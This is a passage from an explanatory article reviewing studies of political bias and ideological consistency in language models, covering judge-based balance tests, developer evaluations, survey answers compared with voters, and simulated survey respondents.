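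Radharapu and colleagues suggest that training for balanced answers may have created only a "facade of neutrality", but a judge can also prefer one case because it is better written. The judges had instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. When they scored the cases separately, the two scores differed by only about one point on average, so some of the definite verdicts may reflect small differences in quality. When GPT-4o had to score the bare words "yes" and "no" on the ProCon questions, it gave both almost the lowest possible score and tied them 95% of the time.

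The researchers also found that a judge's tie rate hardly changed when a different model wrote the arguments, and took this as a sign that judges keep to their original stance. But the tie rate measures only how often a judge picks a side, so a judge could have the same rate in two tests while picking opposite winners.

Even so, the gap is a good reason not to test models by their open answers alone, because a habit of calling political questions debatable could hide belief overkill. Researchers should also ask a model to choose between policies and assess each claim separately, then check whether its assessments of unrelated claims all support its choice.

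### Replaying real conversations

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* also examined what models write in reply to ordinary users, since most people don't ask chatbots to judge pairs of short essays. The researchers found 1,019 political conversations in a large collection of real ChatGPT exchanges and gave each user's question to five newer models. Three other models then labelled all six answers, including ChatGPT's original, as liberal, neutral or conservative, without being told which model wrote each one. All three judges gave valid ratings for 883 conversations, and an answer's final label was the one that at least two of them chose.

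| Model | Conservative (%) | Neutral (%) | Liberal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) | 6.5 | 80.8 | 12.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0 | 64.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9 | 76.2 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 79.6 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1 | 79.4 | 16.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4 | 66.2 | 20.4 |

Most answers from every model were neutral. The rest were more often liberal than conservative, but the lean was milder than the same models showed on survey questions. Grok's overall balance was similar to the original ChatGPT's, but Grok took sides more often in both directions. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance, and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems.

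The judges often disagreed. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.38, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most cases belong in one category, as they do here, but all three judges agreed on only 52% to 64% of answers. Small differences in the table, such as the one between Claude and the original ChatGPT in neutral answers, are therefore not very informative. According to the paper, the judges came from laboratories that had not produced the new answers, but two were Anthropic and Mistral models, and the third came from OpenAI, which made the original ChatGPT. Hiding the names may not have prevented a model from favouring a familiar style.

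In an experiment by the same researchers, 1,523 people discussed policies with chatbots for three minutes at a time. Models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect on people's positions. Instructions to argue for one side increased the effect by 10.6 percentage points. Any lean in ordinary answers may be too weak to persuade people in a short conversation.

A label for the whole answer also gives little information about its reasoning. An answer labeled neutral might carefully compare a policy's costs and benefits, or avoid the question.

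### How often a model gives only one side

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used a finer scale in *IssueBench*. They took 212 issues and 3,916 writing requests from real chatbot conversations and replaced the topic of each request with a blank. They then filled each blank with every issue in neutral, positive and negative wordings, which produced 2.49 million prompts. They tested eight models from late 2024 on a smaller set of 636,000 prompts and collected five answers to each.

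Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted the answers into "only pro", "mostly pro", "neutral or ambivalent", "mostly con", "only con" and refusals. An answer counted as "mostly pro" if it overwhelmingly praised something but briefly mentioned a drawback. Separating "only" from "mostly" makes the study more relevant to belief overkill than one that records just which way an answer leans.

When the wording was neutral, every model had a consistent stance on more than 70% of issues. A stance counted as consistent if at least half of the model's answers on that issue fell in the same category. For GPT-4o-mini, the usual answer was neutral on 69 issues, one-sided with a brief concession on 75, and entirely one-sided on 36. Each of the eight models gave entirely one-sided answers on between 34 and 41 issues.

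Many of these cases are probably not mistakes. The collection includes 25 issues about crimes or hateful ideologies. Domestic violence and the Holocaust are among the issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most consistent, and few people would want an essay on the benefits of domestic violence. Some requests also ask for songs, film scripts or raps, which rarely list drawbacks.

On the other hand, the counts could miss one-sided answers. If 40% of a model's answers about an issue are "only pro" and the rest are spread across the other categories, the model has no consistent stance on that issue, so the issue is left out of the total. Most of the classifier's errors also confused "only" with "mostly", the distinction that matters most here. So Röttger and colleagues provide good evidence that models lean consistently on many issues, but only a rough estimate of how often they leave out the other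 side completely.

### How developers score balance

Companies that make chatbots now run similar tests on their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. The immigration questions include why America is funding "racist border militarization" and why it does not use the military against an invasion.

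A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, checks each answer for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying that view with charged language;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- asymmetric coverage;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

Asymmetric coverage means emphasising one perspective or leaving others out when several are legitimate and the user has not asked for a one-sided explanation. It is the closest of the five to belief overkill, though whether an answer is asymmetric can depend on how the grader reads the question. For example, one of the mildly conservative questions asks for the biggest costs of an open border with Mexico, and a grader could read an answer that gives only costs as biased or as answering what was asked.

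The grader also gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 0 is best. The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored about 30% better than its predecessors. Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common problems, along with personal opinions and amplifying the user's slant. Charged questions caused more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions caused the most. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score 0.

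OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code, so it doesn't indicate how often answers about politics are biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models' answers to paired prompts. One prompt might ask for an argument in favor of the Democratic approach to healthcare, and the other for an argument in favor of the Republican approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers to 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. It counted a pair as even-handed if both answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately checked for refusals and for acknowledgement of opposing views, including caveats that begin with "however" or "although".

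| Model | Even-handed (%) | Acknowledges opposing views (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | – |
| Grok 4 | 96 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 31 |

Anthropic did not give figures for the other two models in its text, but said the four models with figures acknowledged opposing views most often. It first reported 28% for Sonnet 4.5 and later corrected this to 35%. The comparison between companies is imperfect because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which ask for balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

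A model can be highly even-handed and still seldom mention the other side, because two equally one-sided essays count as even-handed. Many of the prompts ask for a persuasive essay or an argument for a given position, so a one-sided answer may be what the user wanted. The test therefore checks whether a model serves users on opposing sides equally well. A model would pass if it argued equally well that gun control has no drawbacks and that it has no benefits, even though both essays would look like belief overkill if people had written them sincerely.

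Graders can also disagree about what counts as even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual cases, more than the 85% Anthropic observed between human graders in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. Claude marked these pairs down. A developer that relied on the more lenient grader might reward answers that avoid the question.

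### Answers that both sides approve of

Researchers can also ask people on each side to rate an answer, rather than asking a model to recognise balance. In the largest such study so far, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 controversial policies. The answers were to 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side, and a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

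Participants stated their position on the issue and then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted the approval ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |
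| Llama Maverick, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Stray and colleagues define the most neutral answer in two steps. They first exclude any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest difference in approval between the two sides. The balanced answer was the most neutral on 60% of the issues, and no other type was the most neutral on more than 15%. Compared with GPT 5.4's usual answers, approval of the balanced ones was 0.08 higher among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals.

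These ratings also offer some evidence on whether human feedback is likely to reward one-sided answers. People rated an answer that took their side only slightly higher than a balanced one, but they rated an answer for the other side much lower. If raters were split evenly between the two sides, a one-sided answer would average about 0.61 and a balanced one about 0.69. A one-sided answer would average higher only if more than about 78% of raters were on its side. Actual training is more complicated, since raters usually compare answers directly and judge much besides politics.

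Some issues were exceptions. Balanced answers on abortion lost 26% of conservatives' approval compared with answers that took their side, and balanced answers on moving police funds to social services lost 14% of liberals' approval. A few participants complained of false balance, including one who wrote that school vouchers had no other side to consider. Others found it dehumanising to apply cost-benefit analysis to moral questions.

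Approval is also little evidence that an answer is correct, since an answer could satisfy both camps by repeating a weak argument that each likes. The researchers chose disputes about values and hope that people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Listing both sides and weighing them

An answer can include both sides and still not help anyone decide. Suppose someone asks whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, and a chatbot replies:

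> Supporters say a congestion charge would reduce traffic and pollution, while critics say it would burden low-paid drivers and hurt shops. Both sides raise important points, and the right choice depends on the city's priorities.

Most of the measures above would treat this as a balanced answer. But it doesn't estimate the size of any effect, or even commit itself to whether shops would suffer. Compare another invented reply:

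> The charge would speed up the buses that most low-paid commuters use. But cleaners who drive in before the buses start would pay about £1,200 a year, which many of them cannot afford. Starting the charge at 7 a.m. would spare most of them and lose little of the benefit, because the roads are quiet before then. With that change the charge is worth having, although some shops would probably lose customers.

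The second reply supports one plan but acknowledges a drawback that would remain under it. Its conclusion also depends on the facts. If cleaners would pay only £12 a year, the argument for starting at 7 a.m. would be much weaker, but the first reply would not need to change.

A reply can also mention an objection and still show belief overkill. A third reply might say that critics' fears for shops are exaggerated and that low-paid workers would gain the most. A grader looking for opposing views could give it credit, even though it treats every consideration as favouring the charge.

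Psychologists score this difference with a measure called integrative complexity. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019) describes its two components, differentiation (recognising more than one perspective on an issue) and integration (showing how those perspectives are connected). Trained coders score a passage from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means the text takes a single view, 3 means it recognises several without connecting them, 5 means it connects them, and 7 means it also sets them within a wider framework. The first reply about the congestion charge would score about 3, and the second would probably reach 5 because it explains how a later start affects both the cost to cleaners and the benefit to everyone else.

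Two searches in early December 2026 found no study that scores language models' answers this way. Scoring by hand is slow, but *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* introduced an automated scorer that uses features of sentence structure and did almost 25% better than earlier ones on the official coding test. A chatbot might get a high score from this type of scorer by writing fluent sentences with "although" and "whereas" without comparing anything. Human coders would be harder to mislead, but they also score the structure of the reasoning and not its accuracy. If the buses in the second reply were already full, its argument would be much weaker, but its score would be the same.

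## What opinion surveys given to models show

Judging whether an essay is balanced takes some interpretation. A survey question has only a few possible answers, and often thousands of people have already answered it, so researchers can ask a model the same question and compare its answer directly with voters' answers. But a one-word answer includes no reasons, so surveys measure constraint better than belief overkill.

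### Models compared with 60,000 voters

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 31 models questions about American policy in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*. They later extended the survey to more than 40 models in a revised version of the paper, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, which is the study that replayed real ChatGPT conversations.

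The 46 questions come from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American voters. They cover abortion, climate, guns, healthcare, immigration, policing, government spending and a few other topics. The researchers told each model to pretend to be a US voter and to answer only "Support" or "Oppose". They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. A low variance means most answers fall on one side.

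| Group | Response variance |
|---|---|
| Models (average) | 0.60 |
| Strong partisans | 0.61 |
| Weak partisans | 0.75 |
| Median voter | 0.79 |

The original title calls models "usually ideologically inconsistent", and a heading in the paper says they are as inconsistent as voters. These figures put models closer to strong partisans. The revised text does contrast models' consistent ideological positions on policy surveys with their votes on bills and court cases.

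The match with strong partisans is only approximate. The 0.61 figure combines strong Democrats with strong Republicans, while nearly all the models lean liberal, so strong Democrats alone would be a better comparison. People also misread questions or answer carelessly, which pushes their answers toward an even split. In the 2025 version, about 12% of voters had a lower variance than the most consistent model.

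### What response variance measures

The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every answer here is +1 or −1, so every square is 1. If m is the average answer, then

variance = 1 − m².

If a share p of the answers falls on one side, m is 2p − 1 or 1 − 2p, and the variance is 4p(1 − p). For 46 questions, this gives the following values.

| Answers on the more common side | Variance |
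|---|---|
| 23 | 1.00 |
| 33 | 0.81 |
| 38 | 0.57 |
| 42 | 0.32 |
| 46 | 0.00 |

Llama 3.1 70B, for example, gave 38 liberal answers and 8 conservative ones, for a variance of 0.57. Its base model and two others had variances between 0.77 and 1.00. The average model's variance of 0.60 corresponds to 37 or 38 answers on one side, and the median voter's 0.79 corresponds to 33 or 34, a gap of about four answers out of 46.

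The formula depends only on the average answer, so respondents count as more consistent the farther their average is from the centre. Someone who tosses a coin for every question will have a variance close to 1. So will a committed libertarian who takes the conservative side on taxes and guns and the liberal side on abortion and policing, even though one principle explains all of those answers.

Swiss referendums provide a real example of a pattern that this measure would miss. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of 48 proposals. It rejected 21 of the 23 progressive proposals and 16 of the 17 conservative ones, so it seems to have been averse to change in either direction. Coded as in the American survey, those 40 votes would count as 22 conservative answers and 18 liberal ones. Their variance would be 0.99, almost the maximum, even though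 the rule "always vote no" predicts 37 of the 40.

The opposite error is also possible. If most of the proposals in a survey were liberal, a model that answered yes to every one would look consistently liberal.

*Large Means Left* (2025) reports that models with more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) lean further left on German policy statements. Aldahoul and colleagues observed in the 2025 version of their paper that larger models tend to be more consistent. The shift in opinion could explain some of the increase in consistency, because if a model already leans left, giving more left-wing answers automatically reduces the variance of its responses.

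The second measure in the American study comes from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a pupil's ability from exam answers. Here it estimates a political position, θ, that runs from liberal to conservative. The probability of a conservative answer to question j is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a and b are particular to that question. The value of b is the position at which a respondent is equally likely to give either answer. The value of a measures how sharply the question separates liberals from conservatives. Fitting the model to everyone's answers gives each respondent an estimated θ and a standard error, which is the uncertainty of that estimate. The revised paper uses 1 divided by the standard error as its measure of inconsistency.

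Unlike response variance, this method gives more weight to questions that separate the two sides well, but it has the same limitation. For respondents who answer every question, the estimate and its standard error depend only on the sum of a over the questions that received a conservative answer. Two people with the same sum therefore get the same standard error, even if one gave a very strange combination of answers.

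The standard error is smallest near the middle of the scale, where the survey has the most questions that distinguish neighbouring positions. A high inverse of the standard error therefore mostly indicates a position near the centre. For this reason, the revision reversed the direction used in the 2025 version, which had treated a larger standard deviation as a sign of inconsistency. By the revised measure, models cover roughly the same range as voters.

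A person-fit statistic would come closer to measuring constraint. Test designers use such statistics to find pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In a political survey, one could pick out a respondent who wants to ban assault rifles but opposes background checks for gun buyers. It would also distinguish someone who answers at random from someone who gives an unusual but recognisable set of answers.

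### Positions that differ by topic

Aldahoul and colleagues also scored the models on each topic separately. On the scale in the table, 0 is the position of the average strong Democrat and 1 is that of the average strong Republican. A model can score below 0 or above 1.

| Topic | Median voter | GPT-4o | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Grok 4 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
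| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.70 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.37 | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| Police | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.44 | −0.18 | 1.11 |
| Spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

GPT-4o was consistently partisan, with a position at or to the left of the average strong Democrat on every topic. Claude and Grok were not, giving strongly Republican answers on guns and strongly Democratic ones on healthcare and spending. DeepSeek showed a similar split involving policing.

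Each score rests on only four to eight questions, so a couple of different answers can change it substantially. The researchers repeated the test with the 2024 edition of the survey, which asked partly different questions. Claude still leaned conservative on guns, scoring 0.99 in a category that combined guns and police, but its abortion score fell from 0.70 to −0.21. Its position on guns looks stable, while its abortion score may depend on which policies the survey included.

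### Bills and court cases

The same team asked models to vote as members of the House of Representatives and as Supreme Court justices. A model read a description of each bill and voted for the bill, voted against it or abstained. For court cases, it usually chose between two labelled decisions. The revised study compares the models with 1,327 members of Congress and 16 justices who served between 2006 and 2026.

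The coding differs from the survey's. A legislator's vote counts as +1 if it matches how most of their party voted and −1 if it does not. A model has no party, so its vote counts as +1 if it matches the Republican majority and −1 if it matches the Democratic one. The last column of the table shows the split of answers that would produce each variance.

| Respondents and task | Variance | Implied split |
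|---|---|---|
| Models, survey (average) | 0.60 | 82 to 18 |
| Models, bills (median) | 0.66 | 79 to 21 |
| Models, court cases (median) | 0.99 | 55 to 45 |
| Members of Congress (median) | 0.19 | 95 to 5 |
| Justices (median) | 0.30 | 92 to 8 |

According to the paper, models are "essentially split 50/50" between the parties on most items. That is true of the court cases, but a variance of 0.66 on bills implies a split of about 79 to 21, nearly as lopsided as the survey answers. So the contrast between opinion surveys and legislation is much weaker than the paper suggests.

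Even this comparison is rough. When a bill has support from both parties, a model that votes for it matches both majorities, so the result depends on how the researchers counted such votes. Members of Congress also know who sponsored a bill and how their leaders want them to vote, while the models had only the description.

Aldahoul and colleagues attribute the scatter to the fact that the liberal or conservative direction of a bill or case is rarely obvious from its text. This is plausible for court cases. A dispute over which court should hear an appeal may divide the justices along familiar lines, yet a voter with firm liberal opinions would not know which side to take. Giving the same case descriptions to ordinary Democrats and Republicans would help test this explanation. If their votes scattered as much as the models' did, the models' scatter would reflect the difficulty of the cases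 rather than a lack of connected views.

The 2025 version also placed the models on a map of Congress based on voting patterns. On the main dimension, which separates the parties, they fell between Democrats and Republicans. That may reflect moderation, but a model that often failed to identify which party would favour a bill might end up in the same place. On the second dimension, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights, the median model was more liberal than 86% of Democrats in Congress. This makes it less likely that the models' answers lacked direction in general.

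The wording of a United Nations resolution can also be a poor guide to the politics behind it. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models to vote on past General Assembly resolutions. GPT-5 supported 96% of the 2,104 resolutions that the United States had opposed and China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) had supported. Gemini supported 83%, Claude Sonnet 65% and DeepSeek 36%.

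The models did not simply take the side of the country that produced them, since GPT-5 would then have opposed most of these resolutions and DeepSeek would have supported them. The paper attributes some of the unanimous support to the general language of the resolutions. All four models, for example, backed a resolution with anti-poverty aims, despite possible reservations about its development framework, when prompted for only a bottom line. Agreeable language cannot explain every vote, because DeepSeek opposed 997 resolutions. But the anti-poverty example has some bearing on belief overkill, because a model that could describe both the aim and the problems of a resolution would still have to reduce them to the single vote that the survey records.

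### Abstract questions and concrete decisions

The Swiss study's comparison of a questionnaire with actual referendums also tests whether survey answers reflect general views. The questionnaire came from Smartvote, a website that matches voters with parliamentary candidates. Models agreed less with parties further to the right on the questionnaire (average correlation −0.77), but tended to agree more with them on the referendums (+0.34). A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict which side it leaned toward on the referendums, though a comparison of only eight models could easily miss a moderate relationship.

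*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* interprets this as a difference between abstract statements and decisions with real trade-offs, but the prompts don't cleanly separate the two. The questionnaire prompts included arguments for and against each proposal, while the main referendum condition included only a short official summary. The questionnaire also had four possible answers, while the referendums had only two. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

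*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) took eight models through twenty multi-turn role-play scenarios that required them to discuss trade-offs and make decisions under competing pressures. The models expressed a broader and stronger set of political values in these scenarios than in answers to direct questions. Making a question more concrete therefore does not always make a model appear more moderate, because the task the model is given also matters.

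### Wording, order and language

A position that changes when someone rephrases the question is weak evidence of a connected set of views. Aldahoul and colleagues checked for such changes in several ways, again using kappa to measure agreement. Repeating the same prompt gave almost identical answers, with a median kappa above 0.95. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect on some models. In the 2025 version, kappa was 0.97 for GPT-4o, 0.76 for Claude Sonnet and 0.60 for Mistral Small. It was −0.01 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B, whose answers seem to have depended on little but the order of the options.

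The instruction to pretend to be a voter also affects models' answers. Removing it left average agreement with the original answers at 0.62, counting a refusal as a different answer. Asking models to answer as language models lowered agreement to 0.53. Refusals explain some of the disagreement, since Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no usable answers in either of these two formats.

Other models answered nearly every question but changed some of their positions. Without the instruction, GPT 5.4 had a kappa of 0.52 on the questions where it chose a side. If about 80% of its answers were liberal both times, that would mean roughly seven of the 46 changed, more than the four that separate the average model from the median voter. Changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the response variance, so a model could give noticeably different answers and keep the same score.

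Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested individual positions by asking nine models about 24 issues, mostly international disputes such as the status of Crimea or Tibet. They worded each question in three ways and used another model to identify the stance of each answer. In 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, at least one wording produced the opposite stance to the others. This happened on one issue for GPT-5 and on 11 for the much smaller Mistral 7B. Eight of the nine models gave inconsistent answers about Kashmir.

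The researchers then tried stronger interventions. They gave models an argument against their original stance, gave them arguments for both sides, reversed the question, or translated it. Only 118 of the 216 stances, or 55%, stayed the same under all of these. Stability varied by issue. No method changed any model's view that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified.

A model's stances can be stable without any principle linking them. For example, it could have learned one fixed answer about Crimea and another about Tibet separately. Changing an answer is also not always a fault, because an opposing argument may contain a good reason to change it.

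Changing the prompt's language had the strongest effect of the methods Alali and colleagues tried. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. In the Swiss study, consistency across German, French, Italian and Romansh ranged from 50% for Mistral to 98% for GPT-5.4. *AI Bias*, which uses World Values Survey questions, found that changing the prompt's language often shifted a model's position by more than the difference between models.

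Sakhawat and colleagues (2026), cited in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance in results and the phrasing of the question less than 2%. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding above, because rephrasing a question within one language is a smaller change than translating it. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in a model's overall position, as they do in its response variance.

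The sensitivity to language suggests that models have absorbed different opinions from texts in different languages. It is harder to explain if each model applies a single set of political views everywhere. The 98% figure for GPT-5.4 suggests that newer models may be less affected, at least on Swiss referendums.

### Questions that divide political allies

Most political survey questions have a recognisable left-wing and right-wing answer, so a model can appear consistent just by recognising which is which. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) avoids this by using 19 questions on which people in the same political camp often disagree. One concerns sex work, which New Zealand and Germany regulate but Sweden makes illegal to buy. Another concerns nuclear power, which Germany has abandoned and France still relies on.

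Models answered on a five-point scale from support for one policy to support for the other, with indifference in the middle. Because neither policy naturally comes first, each question appeared with the policies in both orders. Models rarely chose indifference, and they often answered inconsistently across the two orders. They also tended to choose the next-to-last option.

That last habit can make a model seem to have opinions it does not have. Suppose option 1 is strong support for nuclear power and option 5 is strong support for closing the plants. A model that picks option 4 appears to favour closing them. If it picks option 4 again after the order is reversed, it appears to favour nuclear power. Either answer alone looks like a mild opinion, but comparing them shows that the model has not taken a side.

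When models took a stance, they agreed closely with one another. Partisanship probably doesn't explain this, because the questions don't divide people by party. The models may agree because they learned from similar texts or went through similar post-training. On some issues, the evidence may also support one side, although Nikolaev chose questions on which a reasonable person could take either side.

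### Partisan cues or connected views

A model could give mostly liberal answers because it recognises partisan cues. It might have learned that "ban assault rifles" is a Democratic proposal and "increase border security spending" a Republican one, and usually choose the Democratic side without linking the policies in any other way. Its answers might instead follow from more general views, such as giving priority to the poor or distrusting the police. Or it might have learned each answer separately from texts that mostly leaned the same way. All three would produce low response variance on an ordinary survey.

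When the cues disappear, a model that relies on them should become erratic, while one with general views should still choose policies that fit those views, provided it understands what the policies do. The scatter on court cases and the inconsistency on Nikolaev's questions both favor the cue explanation. The bills are weaker evidence, because models were almost as one-sided on them as on the survey.

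The topic scores fit neither explanation well. Gun control is among the most recognisable partisan issues in American politics, so a model that followed Democratic party cues should give liberal answers about it. Claude and Grok did not, even though they gave strongly liberal answers about healthcare. A general political outlook could produce that combination only if it were an unusual one. The combination is easier to explain if the models learned their answers topic by topic.

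Alali and colleagues' questions about China come closer to testing for belief overkill because they cover several judgments about one country. They asked models whether China respects the rights of minorities, whether it violates human rights in Xinjiang, and whether it is justified in governing Tibet, in its South China Sea claims, and in building artificial islands. Six of the nine models took the anti-China side on all five questions. DeepSeek, a model from a Chinese company, took the pro-China side on all five. Gemini and Mistral gave mixed answers.

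Some of this alignment is reasonable. The questions about minorities and Xinjiang overlap, as do the two about the sea. Someone who believes that China mistreats Uyghurs may also have good reason to object to its rule in Tibet. But the treatment of Uyghurs has little bearing on who owns a reef in the South China Sea. DeepSeek's answers to these questions all leaned one way, and those of six other models leaned the opposite way. This pattern would be expected if a general attitude toward China influenced the separate answers, but it would also appear if the developers or the training texts had supplied each answer individually. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

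An experiment could separate the explanations by changing the cues while keeping the policy the same. Researchers could present the same obscure bill in four ways: with its original text, the name of the party that sponsored it, the name of the other party, or a plain account of what it would do. If a model's vote followed the party name even when the name was wrong, it would be relying on the cue. If the plain account alone made its votes more consistent, it would be judging the bills by their effects. To test for belief overkill as well, the researchers could ask in a separate context what each bill would cost. If a model's estimate rose when the sponsor's name changed, it would be adjusting a factual judgment to fit a political one.

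## What simulated survey respondents show

A model that answers a survey as itself gives only one set of answers, which cannot show how opinions go together across a population, so researchers have one model play many people. They put the age, education, party and other details of someone who answered a real survey into a persona prompt, then ask the model the same questions. They repeat this for everyone in the survey to produce a simulated public, or "silicon sample", which they can compare with the real respondents.

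Much of the interest in silicon samples is commercial, because they cost far less than interviewing people, and buyers often just want accurate averages. But a simulation can match every average and still get constraint wrong, because constraint depends on how often the same people hold both of two opinions. If 70% of people support a carbon tax and 60% support more spending on veterans, the share who support both could be anything from 30% to 60%.

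### Two measures of constraint

The simpler measure is the average correlation between answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care. Researchers usually ignore the sign of each correlation, because it depends on how the questions are worded. They leave out pairs of questions on the same topic, since anyone who wants to ban assault rifles will probably want background checks too.

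The other measure comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of answers on which respondents differ most. In American surveys this is often something like a left-right scale. If a survey has p questions and researchers put all the answers on a common scale, the first component's share of the variance is λ₁/p, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. In the simple case where every pair of answers has the same positive correlation r,

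share = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p.

With 52 questions, the share is 2% if the answers are uncorrelated, 12% if r is 0.1 and 31% if r is 0.3. With nine questions, it is 11% even with no correlation, so the 44.2% that Joshi reports from a nine-question survey would be more striking in a longer one. Comparisons between models and people therefore need to use the same questions.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, made this comparison for 28 models, using 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. Besides the first component's share, they used a measure based on the determinant of the correlation matrix. The determinant is 1 when no answers are correlated and 0 when some answers exactly predict another, so it also reflects connections that the first component misses. Across models, constraint was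 substantially higher among simulated respondents than among real ones. The simulated answers followed the main dimension too closely and lacked some of the smaller patterns found in real opinion.

Barrie and Cerina also found that accounting for the traits in the persona prompts reduced constraint much more for the models than for people. Two real people of the same age, education and party have different friends and experiences, which can influence their views on several issues at once, while a simulated person has only the description. This contrast is partly built into any study that asks each question in a fresh context, because the persona is then the only thing that could connect a model's answers.

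### How much party explains

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gives exact figures for three newer models. The study used an online survey of 622 people about five policy areas, a survey of 1,284 people about federal spending, and the 2024 General Social Survey. Each persona prompt gave a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. In the table, a value of 1 means the same result as among real people.

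| Model and survey | Correlation between unrelated issues | Share of variance explained by party | Spread of opinion within parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, policy | 1.73 | 3.18 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 2.46 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, spending | 1.58 | 2.74 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-4-26B, policy | 2.80 | 4.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-4-26B, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 3.21 | 0.63 |
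| Gemma-4-26B, spending | 2.04 | 3.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, policy | 4.65 | 7.56 | 0.41 |

Sampling error can't explain differences this large. When Bang and colleagues compared two groups of real respondents in the same way, the ratio for unrelated issues was between 0.98 and 1.08. Converse compared voters with candidates and found that the voters' opinions were only loosely connected. These simulated voters are more like the candidates.

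Qwen and Gemma exceeded the human level of correlation even though the procedure should have made their correlations too low. The researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the options for each question and drew each answer independently. Independent draws lose any correlation between opinions among members of the same party. When the researchers drew answers this way from each party's real distribution, without a language model, the correlations on the policy survey were only 0.49 of the human level. To exceed the human level, the models must have tied the answers much too closely to the persona.

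GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, was the most extreme on every measure, but unlike the other models, it answered all 14 questions in one call because its interface did not provide probabilities. It could therefore fit later answers to earlier ones, or settle on a type of person first. Its answers were also less noisy than real people's. Two runs with the same persona agreed 1.38 times as well as real people's answers ten days apart. Since noise lowers correlations, a rough adjustment for this would reduce the model's 4.65 to about 3.4, still higher than any figure for the other models. Asking GPT-6.1-Sol one question per call would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the shared context.

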